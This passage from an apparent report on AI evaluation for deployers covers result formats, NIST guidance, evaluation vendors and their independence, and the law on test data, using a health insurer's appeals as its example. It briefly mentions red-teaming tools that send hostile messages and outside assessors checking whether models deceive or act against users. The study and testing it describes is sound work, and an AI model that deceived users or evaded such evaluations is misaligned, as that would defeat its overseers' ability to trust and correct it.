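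In the item-level file, the row for one appeal would hold the text sent to the model, the agreed outcome ("pay"), the model's reply ("uphold the refusal"), how the software extracted the answer from the reply, and the score (0). For an agent, a row holds the whole exchange, including every use of a tool. A row can also carry a hash, a short code computed from the input and the correct answer. If the insurer later corrects the agreed outcome of an appeal, the hash in that row will change. Anyone comparing a run from before the correction with one from after it can then see that the appeal was scored against different answers.

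The schema requires so little that a record can pass the automatic check without any generation settings or item-level results. Batzner and colleagues chose this because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results. That reason doesn't apply to the insurer's own future runs, so the insurer should make the optional fields compulsory in its contracts with testing firms.

The field for the evaluator's relation to the model's developer also doesn't suit the insurer well. Its labels are "first party" for the developer, "third party" for an independent body and "self" for whoever submits the record. The insurer didn't develop the model, but it is hardly independent, since it built the system around the model and wants to use it. An auditor would need to know that, and none of the labels shows it.

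### Why nominally identical tests give different scores

The reason to record so much detail is that scores often differ even when everyone believes the test was the same. The best-known example that Batzner and colleagues give is LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta. It scored 63.7 with HELM and 48.8 with lm-evaluation-harness on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The same team also reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three small open models and compared the results with HELM's published records item by item, which revealed details that a published total would have hidden. On one benchmark, they could not compare any items because a change in the order of the data had led the same recipe to select different examples. On another, the published outputs of the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced answers that earned low but non-zero scores. On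 a third, about 92% of the item scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' replies.

Sometimes two scripts differ only in their arithmetic. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction loss and N is the length of the text. One script the team examined measures length in tokens and another measures it in words. From the same loss, the first script gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 and the second gives 8.79.

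In agent tests, a change of harness can help one model and hurt another. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching from the CORE-Agent harness to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42.2% to 77.8% but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's from 51.1% to 42.2%. An insurer therefore can't measure the effect of a harness on its old model and subtract it from the new model's score.

A shared format makes such differences visible only if people fill it in. By May 2026, the project's public database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 reporting formats. In about 98% of its rows, the platform that served the model was missing or unknown. Most of the rows come from academic papers, which often report little more than a score, and converting those results to the shared format can't recover details the original evaluator left out.

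### Evaluation Cards and OpenEval

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a reporting layer to Every Eval Ever. The layer combines the run records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. For each result, it shows whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. Researchers see the names of missing fields, while regulators and other readers see a plain-language explanation, for example that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

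The team applied the cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation, or about three of the 28 fields. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the calculation ignores sampling error.

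Developers' own reports gave the least detail. On 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers filled in none of the basic settings and the outsiders filled in 16.6%. These gaps give the insurer a practical reason to run its own tests, because it can't reconstruct most published scores well enough to learn from them. The figures are weak evidence of how well deployers document their private tests, which the database doesn't contain. Deployers may do better because they need to repeat their own runs, or worse because nobody outside sees the results.

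In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators should normally publish every item, response and score. Readers can't tell from an average score whether a benchmark contains faulty questions, whether models have found a shortcut, or whether a rising score reflects contamination. Each benchmark run already produces the data needed to check for these problems, but evaluators routinely discard it after computing the average.

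The team built OpenEval, a public archive, to show that such releases are feasible. An earlier version held 10 million responses to 155,000 items, and it has since grown to more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Every Eval Ever organizes records by run, whereas OpenEval organizes them by item and lists every model's response under each one. OpenEval also stores the original item separately from the text the model received. Organizing records by item would help the insurer find appeals that every model version gets wrong. The insurer could do this with Every Eval Ever records by sorting the rows, provided it had saved them.

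Jiang and colleagues consider the obvious objections to publication, contamination and extra work, to be manageable. Contamination is a more serious risk for a deployer than for a public benchmark, because the insurer may have no other source of test cases. Jiang and colleagues ask for release only where it is legal and ethical, so their proposal would not require the insurer to publish its customers' medical details. Their argument still supports keeping item-level results and letting an auditor examine them in confidence.

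Some software developers outside research are considering these formats. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, has four separate projects that test AI features, with no shared format. In a 2026 proposal, Drupal developers suggest using Every Eval Ever for results and a structure for test cases and graders that matches Inspect's datasets and scorers. They would put Drupal-specific details in the schema's free-form fields, so each project could keep its current tools. The proposal's space for a decision was still blank in June.

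Large vendors also have their own formats. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* requires only a problem number and a score in each row, and each problem must keep its number in every run. That would be enough to compare two model versions item by item, but an investigator would learn almost nothing from it about why an appeal failed.

### Guidance on how to test

NIST has drafted voluntary guidance whose intended readers include deployers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, while NIST AI 800-3 deals with the statistics. A final version of NIST AI 800-2 had apparently not appeared by July, when an international guide still cited the January draft.

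AI 800-2 mainly helps organisations that want to use benchmarks. A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), is more useful to an insurer that has to build a test for its own appeals. It describes a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the insurer, one event might be a run of the 400 appeals and another a trial in which employees review the system's recommendations. NIST published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. The framework gives deployers a way to plan their tests but no common format for the results.

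NIST's newest draft concerns uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. NIST opened the draft for comment on 24 November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026), and comments are due by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's current term for AI, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

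The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the July guide for third-party evaluators. One of the guide's most useful points for the insurer is that graders and marking criteria should always stay the same when comparing models, but the insurer may adapt prompts and settings to each model to find out what that model can do. The guide also advises evaluators to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

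The guide leaves out most of what a deployer does. It assumes that the evaluator uses existing tests, and it doesn't explain how to build new ones or interpret results. It also excludes red teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Many of its practices apply to agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. These limits are reasonable for a first document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will next pay particular attention to agents. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has separately published advice on testing whole systems, including how to build realistic test environments and datasets.

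Formal standards have moved more slowly. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing that builds on their older standards for software testing. Other parts of the 42119 series, including one on red teaming, were still in preparation at the end of that year. The EU has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, but they missed their 2025 deadline. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The first of these standards to reach public consultation, prEN 18286 in October 2025, covers a provider's quality management rather than the format of tests or records.

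### What is missing for deployers

Most of this work serves people who compare models on public benchmarks. Even NIST's new testing platform grades models on data that NIST supplies (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A deployer can use the same formats but has to add several things that matter in a private test of a whole system.

The most important is a description of the whole system. Every Eval Ever has standard fields for the model and for some of the surrounding system, such as prompts and tools, but not for the version of the insurer's policy documents, its input filter or the employee who confirms each recommendation. The insurer can put these in free-form fields, but an auditor's software won't be able to interpret them. Two records could therefore look like tests of the same system even if the insurer had replaced half of it between tests.

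A deployer also needs to record why an answer is correct. There is no standard field for the date of the policy behind an appeal's agreed outcome, the names of the reviewers, or whether they disagreed.

The schema also has no agreed way to mark which fields an auditor, a regulator or a customer may see, or to produce a redacted copy that someone can still match to the original. This is a privacy problem because every row of the item-level file must include the input, so the insurer's file would be as sensitive as the appeals.

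Finally, test records and production logs remain separate. An investigator may want to know whether a failure in real use resembles any case the insurer tested, which is much easier to check if the records and logs use the same identifiers. Drupal's developers think the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software monitoring, come closest to a common format for AI system logs, but they see no clear winner yet.

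None of this requires a new standard. An insurance industry body could agree on a short list of extra fields, make some of the optional fields compulsory, and publish these changes as an addition to Every Eval Ever. The insurer can start before then by keeping its test items in plain text, its graders in open-source code, and its results in the existing schema with its own additions.

### The risk of standardising too early

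AI testing methods are still changing quickly, and a standard adopted now could lock in poor ones. Evaluators already tend to keep using tests that are no longer useful. Jiang and colleagues give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for offensive output, which by 2023 could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT but remained in wide use beyond 2024. The formats for recording results are also immature. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* of comments on its own schema, one reviewer raised the basic question of whether two runs of the same model with different settings would share an identifier.

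The usual reply is that a result format records which method was used but doesn't require any particular one. The insurer can replace its LLM judge next year and still store the results in the same fields. New versions of Every Eval Ever add fields without rewriting old records, and its database keeps conflicting results side by side. Evaluators can also use item-level records to find faulty questions and unreliable graders.

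This reply is convincing for formats, except that the schema requires a numerical score for every result. Even a rating such as "low" or "medium" has to become a number. A doctor's written opinion of a draft reply would fit only in a free-form field, which software would probably ignore. The International Network similarly says that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

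The objection is much stronger against testing procedures, especially if a regulator or a customer makes one compulsory. A company that must pass a particular test has good reason to keep running it after better ones exist. Testing practice for agents isn't yet settled enough to justify such a requirement. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST new findings on how reliably agents perform, and the science will probably keep advancing after the final text appears. It makes more sense to agree now on what a record should contain, since nobody can recover results that a deployer never saved, and to keep testing procedures voluntary until more deployers have tried them.

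## Who sells evaluation, and how independent are the sellers?

A common format would let the insurer move its records from one tester to another, but the insurer would still have to choose which one to hire. Deployers can buy testing from the company that supplies their model, a separate software vendor, a testing or audit firm, or a company that publishes rankings. Some certifiers also work with liability insurers, which cover a business against claims from people it has harmed. Many of these sellers earn their fees from the company they test or need its cooperation to test it.

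### What each seller keeps

Contracts vary, but these are the usual arrangements.

| Seller | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Where the records sit | Can the deployer export them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own platform | The deployer, alongside its model bill | The deployer | The provider's servers | Yes, while the service is open |
| Separate software platform | The deployer | The deployer, often using the vendor's ready-made measures | The vendor's cloud or the deployer's own machines | Usually; most easily if the deployer hosts the tool |
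| Testing or audit firm | The organisation under test | The firm and the client together | The firm's platform or the client's | Only as far as the contract provides |
| Leaderboard company | Customers for private tests, or investors and donors | The company | The company's servers | Scores are public, but items often stay secret |
| Certifier tied to a liability insurer | The organisation that wants the certificate | The certifier, through its standard | The certifier's files | The certificate, and other records by agreement |

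A provider's platform gives the deployer full control over the content of the tests but little over their storage. OpenAI's *Working with evals*, the manual for the service that closed in November, instructs customers to upload each test item and its correct answer. Any test of a hosted model sends the questions to the provider, but a test on the provider's platform also gives it the answers and the scores.

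Separate platforms offer more choice about storage. Galileo, for example, was available as a hosted service, in a private cloud or on the customer's premises, according to Techzine's *Cisco strengthens AI observability by acquiring Galileo*. It came with more than twenty ready-made measures, such as whether an answer keeps to the documents supplied. These save work, but a draft reply can keep to the policy documents and still refuse a valid claim.

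Testing and audit firms sell very different services under similar names. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told fathomai that "AI audit" might mean a check of a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes, which require different work. In *The role of assurance in an agentic ecosystem*, Deloitte expects outside assurance teams to concentrate on whether a client's governance works rather than repeat technical tests. So an insurer could pay for an audit that never tests the system on any appeals. It should agree on what the audit will cover before signing, and ask for the item-level results along with the final report.

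Leaderboard companies choose their own tests and have good reason to keep them private, since published items soon end up in models' training data. Vals AI, for example, evaluates models on legal, financial and medical work. The insurer can read Vals AI's scores but can't run the test items on its own system.

Certification tied to insurance is an old idea. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty business owners formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now certify cars and medical devices. The AI equivalent is very young. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers insurance together with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The arrangement is attractive because a liability insurer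 loses money if it covers a badly tested system. But the insurer will care most about failures that lead to expensive claims, and a customer who gives up after a wrongful refusal may never file one.

Some companies buy none of these. Wang, in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, argues that AI companies increasingly build their own evaluation because outside platforms cannot capture what makes a product good. Wang, a co-founder of the AI start-up Kaon AI, offers no figures, so this is one founder's impression. The measures he favours, such as whether users return, also suit a chatbot companion much better than an insurer, because a customer who keeps coming back about an appeal is probably unhappy.

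### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo is the clearest case of a model provider buying a tool that customers use to test models, including those of the provider's rivals. Ian Webster began it in his spare time while leading language-model engineering at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The software simulates an attacker by sending an application hostile messages, recording which ones succeed and refining them. It can also run ordinary tests like the insurer's appeals. Webster and Michael D'Angelo turned the project into a company in 2024 and raised about $23.4 million from investors.

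On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses create and run AI agents. Frontier's early customers included the insurer State Farm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were not public. OpenAI said that Frontier would gain built-in security tests and reports that help customers document their testing. A business that relied on these features would get its agents, their tests and the evidence that they work from one company.

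OpenAI also said that more than 25% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, trusted Promptfoo's tools. That is over 125 companies, but when Promptfoo raised money in July 2025, it counted just over 30 running its paid platform. The number may have grown, but the two figures probably measure different things. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo wrote of "teams at" a quarter of these companies, which could include a few engineers using the free version. They also reported 130,000 monthly active developers and a staff of 23. All of these numbers come from the two companies in the deal.

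The founders promised that Promptfoo would remain open source, keep serving its customers and continue to support models from many providers. OpenAI pledged to keep the current licence, according to The Next Web. These promises mattered to OpenAI's competitors too, since Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

OpenAI appears to have kept these promises so far. In June it recommended Promptfoo to customers leaving Evals, still described it as open source and told them they could choose providers there. Sacra, the company-research site that published *Procurement Barriers Favor In-Provider Evals*, lists Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the supported providers in its profile of Promptfoo.

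The open-source licence offers protection, since other programmers could develop a copy if OpenAI dropped the project. But a testing tool goes out of date quickly unless someone adds new models, updates the attacks and fixes faults, and OpenAI now employs the people who know the code best. It could favour its own products without breaking any promise, such as by supporting its new models on release day and a rival's a month later, or by reserving the best features for Frontier. Customers can watch for both, and they should also check which model is the default judge, because a judge from one provider might give higher scores to the style of that provider's models.

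### Other companies that changed hands

At least eight sales or similar deals involving evaluation and testing companies took place in 2025 and 2026.

| Company | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | CoreWeave | Renting out computing power for AI | Completed May 2025 |
| Humanloop | Anthropic (hired the team) | AI models | August 2025 |
| Statsig | OpenAI | AI models | Announced 2 September 2025 |
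| Langfuse | ClickHouse | Databases | Announced 16 January 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI models | Announced 9 March 2026 |
| Galileo | Cisco | Networking and business software | Announced 9 April 2026, since completed |
| Arize | Dynatrace | Software monitoring | Announced 13 August 2026, completed by 2 October |
| Haize Labs | Beacon Software | Owning small software companies | Announced 17 September 2026 |

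Model providers made three of the eight deals, and Humanloop's customers fared worst. Humanloop helped businesses manage and evaluate AI applications. *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) reports that Anthropic hired the company's three founders and several engineers but did not technically acquire its assets. Humanloop (2025) nevertheless told customers, in a notice dated 13 August, that the platform would close on 8 September and that all data would then become permanently inaccessible. Customers had 26 days to export their records, while OpenAI later gave users of Evals 180 days.

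Statsig is a looser fit, since it helps companies test new software features on groups of users. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it would operate independently and continue to serve existing customers. A later job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, describes a Statsig team within OpenAI whose systems help OpenAI release its own products. Outside customers may still get good service, but the team now also serves OpenAI, its owner.

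The other five buyers have less interest in which model scores best on a test. A database or monitoring company mostly wants customers to stay on its platform, so the greater risk is lock-in. Langfuse's founders promised to keep the product open source and let customers go on hosting it themselves (Clemens, Marc and Max, 2026, *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*). Cisco folded Galileo into its monitoring business, where Splunk now sells it as Splunk Agent Observability. Dynatrace agreed to pay about $915 million in cash and stock for Arize (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*) and has completed the purchase (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*). CoreWeave is a less clear case because model providers are among its major customers.

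Independent testers can also disappear without a model provider's involvement, as happened with Haize Labs. It carried out red teaming for leading AI developers, sold an evaluation platform to large companies and ran a free programme for small businesses. Its staff are now the research group of Beacon, which owns 45 software companies (Dina, 2026, *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*). Because they work for the owner of those companies' products, they are no longer third-party testers of them, though the companies may well get safer AI as a result.

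### How payment, access and ownership create conflicts

How payment affects an evaluator depends on why the client wants the test. If the insurer hires a firm to help it choose between two models, it wants to learn about every fault, and a flattering report would cost it money. If the insurer wants a report to show a regulator or a large customer, it would prefer a pass. A firm that hopes for more work can then choose easy cases, or test a tidy demonstration instead of the live system, without saying anything false. The same problem arises when the insurer is the buyer and a vendor shows it a report that the vendor paid for.

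Koivula and Tlaie list financial conflicts of interest besides fees. For example, a tester may get most of its income from one AI company, its employees may still own shares in a former employer, and its assessors may later take jobs at the companies they assessed. The main case they cite is Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

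An evaluator can refuse payment and still depend on the company it evaluates. The best recent evidence comes from the agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The lab will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception, and neither it nor its staff will accept payment. But OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

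These terms include some safeguards. Transluce controls the rest of its report, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and can say whether redactions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce also hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with deeper access. The plan is sensible, but it gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even though no money changes hands.

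Another of the four, Apollo Research, is already in a dispute over access. It says OpenAI narrowed its four-month pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect this, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's refusal counts in favour of its independence, but it is awkward for an evaluator to criticise a company that might one day offer to buy it.

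These four assess a provider from the inside. The insurer's testers need much less access, because they can send appeals through the insurer's own system and read the responses. They would depend on the provider mainly for an explanation, for example if results changed overnight when the insurer had changed nothing.

The owner of a testing tool can affect results through technical choices that look neutral. As the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, a harness that suits one provider's features can reverse the ranking of two models. A provider that owns the tool chooses the default settings and profits if its own model scores higher. There is no sign that OpenAI has used Promptfoo to favor its own models, and outsiders can inspect the open-source code. An insurer about to choose a supplier can still run a small check by testing both models on fifty appeals with an unrelated tool to see whether the gap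 between them stays about the same.

### The case for using the provider's tools

The best argument for provider-run evaluation is convenience, which affects whether testing happens at all. Sacra argues that provider-built tools don't need to be better than independent ones because they are easier to approve. A bank or hospital can use them under its existing contract, cloud account and security review, while an outside platform needs its own approvals, often before it can receive any documents. The provider's tool is probably also cheaper, since the deployer doesn't need a second subscription or a legal review of a second contract.

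At least at first, privacy is also a reason to test on the provider's platform. The insurer's live system already sends medical notes to the provider, so testing there involves no additional company. A hosted outside platform gives one more business a copy of the notes that it could lose or leak.

The privacy argument is much weaker against a tool that the insurer runs on its own machines. Such a tool also involves no new company, and it keeps the agreed outcomes and the scores away from the provider. But it takes staff time, so the best choice depends largely on whether the deployer has engineers. An insurer with engineers should host its own tool. Some testing on a provider's platform is better than an independent evaluation that the purchasing department never approves, so a small clinic without engineers might reasonably use the provider's tool, provided that it downloads the item-level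 results after every run.

Providers may also have technical advantages. Webster and D'Angelo said that joining OpenAI would give them access to research on the models, which could help them find weaknesses that outsiders miss. That is plausible for security testing, but such access is less relevant to deciding whether the insurer should have paid an appeal, because the insurer's own staff know the policies.

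### What deployers and evaluators told Fathom

Fathom, a non-profit that publishes the fathomai newsletter, interviewed buyers and sellers in this market in 2026. It takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers, but it wants more independent assurance. It also quotes only a handful of people, so the interviews are better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

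Buyers doubted the validation that sellers showed them. In Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, Dave Garland of Second Century Ventures, the investment arm of the US National Association of Realtors, said he first asks who validated a product "and under whose financial leverage". He dismissed badges that a company buys after a limited demonstration as marketing. He also complained that vendors rely on the reputation of the model inside their product, which he compared to calling a car safe because its engine is reliable. He tests vendors by asking whether they will accept liability if the system fails.

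Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai Health System in New York, said that hiring outside auditors for every use would be unworkable, but that it becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions. By that rule, the insurer might hire an outside firm to test how the system recommends refusals and use its own staff to check the tone of draft replies.

Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told fathomai that outsiders can't tell which firms are able to do evaluations, because an impressive LinkedIn profile doesn't show that someone has done one before. Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known names. Brown would start with accreditation, in which a recognised body checks the evaluators. Sullivan also wanted accreditors to oversee audit firms, because a business paid by its clients will never look fully impartial. Rumman Chowdhury said that pure independence is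 "nearly impossible" while the field is so undeveloped.

Chowdhury says that in every engagement she helps the client define good performance, because clear standards don't exist. Involving the client is often right, since an insurer, for example, knows more about appeals than any tester does. But it also lets the company under test help set the pass mark, and it makes two firms' results hard to compare.

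Until accreditation exists, the insurer can ask a firm what share of its income comes from AI providers, whether its staff own shares in those providers, and which similar systems it has tested. The insurer can also give the firm a copy of the system with five deliberate faults, such as an outdated policy or a missing medical file, and count how many the firm finds, which is better evidence of its ability than its marketing.

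### Lessons from auditing and product testing

In older professions, it is normal for the party being examined to pay the examiner. Companies pay their own financial auditors, and manufacturers pay for the safety tests behind marks such as the Underwriters Laboratories (UL) mark on electrical goods. Other rules make this arrangement tolerable. US auditors apply common accounting principles, may not hold a financial stake in their clients and, since the Enron and WorldCom scandals, answer to a public oversight board. Product testers work from a published standard, so a manufacturer cannot negotiate an easier test for its own product. AI evaluators have few such rules, and it is unsettled who is liable when a system that passed an evaluation later causes harm.

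The comparison also has technical limits. An auditor examines accounts for a fixed period, and a toaster will behave tomorrow much as it does today, but the insurer's system may change whenever someone updates the model, the instructions or the policy documents. A useful certificate would have to name the exact versions tested and lapse when one of them changes significantly.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

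With a common fund, AI companies would no longer pay their assessors directly. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, each leading AI company would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. An independent non-profit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors. In mid-2025, the largest companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large US companies pay for their financial audits. A company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million, so the money for testing would grow with the industry.

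The plan also has rules against slower forms of influence. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

The main advantage of a fund is that a company could no longer drop an assessor for writing a critical report. But voluntary contributors could still threaten to leave or press for friendly board members, so the fund would work much better if the law required companies to pay into it. A fund also can't guarantee access. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI but still has to ask it for permission to see more.

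Koivula and Tlaie designed their fund for testing models, so it would not pay for tests of an insurer's appeals system. Health insurers could set up a similar fund that assigns the testers, with each insurer paying in proportion to the number of appeals its AI handles. The insurers would need to agree on which decisions should get outside testing and what a tester must deliver. They would also have to keep the fund independent, because insurers that jointly pay for their own testing share an interest in lenient testers.

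## Who owns test sets and records under law and contract?

Whichever seller the insurer chooses, different laws will let different people control particular uses of its 400 appeals, rather than giving them a single owner. Copyright restricts copying, trade secrecy law restricts the misuse of confidential information, and data protection law gives rights to the people whom the information describes. Contracts settle most other questions, including whether the insurer can get its records back.

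### Copyright, secrecy and the database right

Copyright protects original expression but not facts, so different parts of a single suite can have different copyright holders, and some parts can have none.

| Part of the suite | Who probably holds the copyright |
|---|---|
| Customer's letter | The customer who wrote it |
| Medical notes | The doctor or hospital, if the notes are original enough |
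| Policy wording | Usually the insurer |
| Agreed outcome ("pay") | Nobody |
| The selection of 400 appeals | The insurer, if choosing them took some creativity |
| Grader code | The programmer's employer, often a testing firm |
| Replies drafted by the model | Nobody |
| Scores | Nobody |

The insurer's copyright claim to the selection of appeals is weak. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that an alphabetical telephone directory lacked the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. A random sample of appeals is best for estimating an error rate, but it probably lacks that creativity too.

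Customers are unlikely to sue over letters copied into a private test. Ownership of a testing firm's work is a more practical concern, because a US contractor normally keeps the copyright in what it writes unless a signed contract transfers it. The Copyright Act lists "a test" and "answer material for a test" among the few kinds of commissioned work that can belong to the client from the start, if both sides agree in writing. It is an open question whether this covers test items for an AI system, and grader code isn't on the list. The insurer should have the firm transfer its rights in everything it writes for the suite.

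The model's draft replies have no human author, and a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work made purely by AI cannot have a US copyright. A customer who "owns" such output cannot use copyright to stop others from using identical text (Terms.Law, 2024).

Trade secret law suits a private test set better. US and EU law both protect information that is valuable because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Each customer knows their own appeal, but only the insurer knows which 400 appeals it tests with and which outcomes its reviewers agreed on. The protection ends once the items become public, and it doesn't stop a competitor from building a similar set from its own files.

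It also depends on how the insurer's staff handle the files. A blog post, tianpan.co's *Eval Datasets Are Customer Data With a Right Answer Attached*, describes engineers who copy real conversations from production logs into a spreadsheet, add the correct answers and save the result in a shared folder. The items then end up on contractors' laptops, in published examples and sometimes, by mistake, in a model's training data. The post has no figures on how often this happens, but an insurer that worked this way would struggle to show it had taken reasonable steps.

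The EU has a separate right for databases. Someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part. But in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that money spent on creating the data doesn't count. The insurer's reviewers create the agreed outcomes, so much of its spending may not count. Its spending on finding suitable appeals and checking each one against the old policies is more likely to count. The right is for makers based in the EU, and US law has no equivalent.

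### Personal data in the appeals

Data protection law applies no matter who owns the files. tianpan.co argues that a test item is more sensitive than the log it came from, because it adds a verdict and is kept longer. A company may delete its logs after a few months but keep the test items for years. European case law gives the point about verdicts some support. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's notes on whether a customer's appeal deserved to succeed are probably that customer's personal data.

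Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the insurer needs a lawful basis for reusing appeals as tests, a further justification for using health data, and a limit on how long it keeps the appeals. Customers can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, for its deletion. If three customers had their appeals deleted, the suite would shrink to 397 appeals and the old totals would no longer be comparable. An insurer that has the result for each appeal can drop those three from its old runs and compare the rest.

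HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, generally lets a health insurer use patient information to check the quality of its own work, but requires a special contract with any vendor that handles the information. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement likewise barred customers from sending protected health information without a signed healthcare addendum. The insurer needs such an addendum for test runs as well as live use.

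The insurer could avoid many of these duties by removing everything that identifies a customer. HIPAA's simpler method requires it to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more precise than a year. Without those dates, some appeals would be useless as tests, such as one about whether treatment began before the policy did. Shifting all the dates in a file by the same number of days would preserve the order of events, but the insurer would then generally need HIPAA's other method, in which a qualified expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. The insurer could instead use invented appeals, but these may be easier or harder than real ones.

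Privacy law can also help the insurer recover its suite. The GDPR requires a contract with any company that handles personal data on the insurer's behalf. That contract must oblige the company to return or delete the data, as the insurer chooses, when the service ends. HIPAA contracts contain a similar duty where return or destruction is feasible. Because these duties apply to personal data, the insurer may have a stronger legal right to recover 400 real appeals than 400 invented ones.

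### Ownership, training and retention in providers' terms

The main model providers offer customers similar rights on paper. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let customers keep ownership of their inputs and assigned them OpenAI's rights, "if any", in the outputs. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. Its *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the assignment still in place in August.

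Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version for US government buyers, divide the rights in the same way and treat the customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information. But Anthropic assigns the outputs "subject to" the customer's compliance with the terms, so ownership could be disputed if the customer breaches them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* records that Anthropic's standard commercial terms date from June 2025 and were still current on 21 October 2026.

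These clauses refer to inputs and outputs, not to test suites. The appeals and the instructions to an LLM judge are clearly inputs, and the model's replies are outputs. Scores computed by a provider's testing tool are probably outputs too, though a contract for such a tool should say so. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not count metadata tags and resource identifiers as the customer's content, and Google Cloud's *Service Terms* contain a similar exclusion. If an insurer recorded the model version of each run only in a tag, the ownership clause would not cover that essential part of its evidence.

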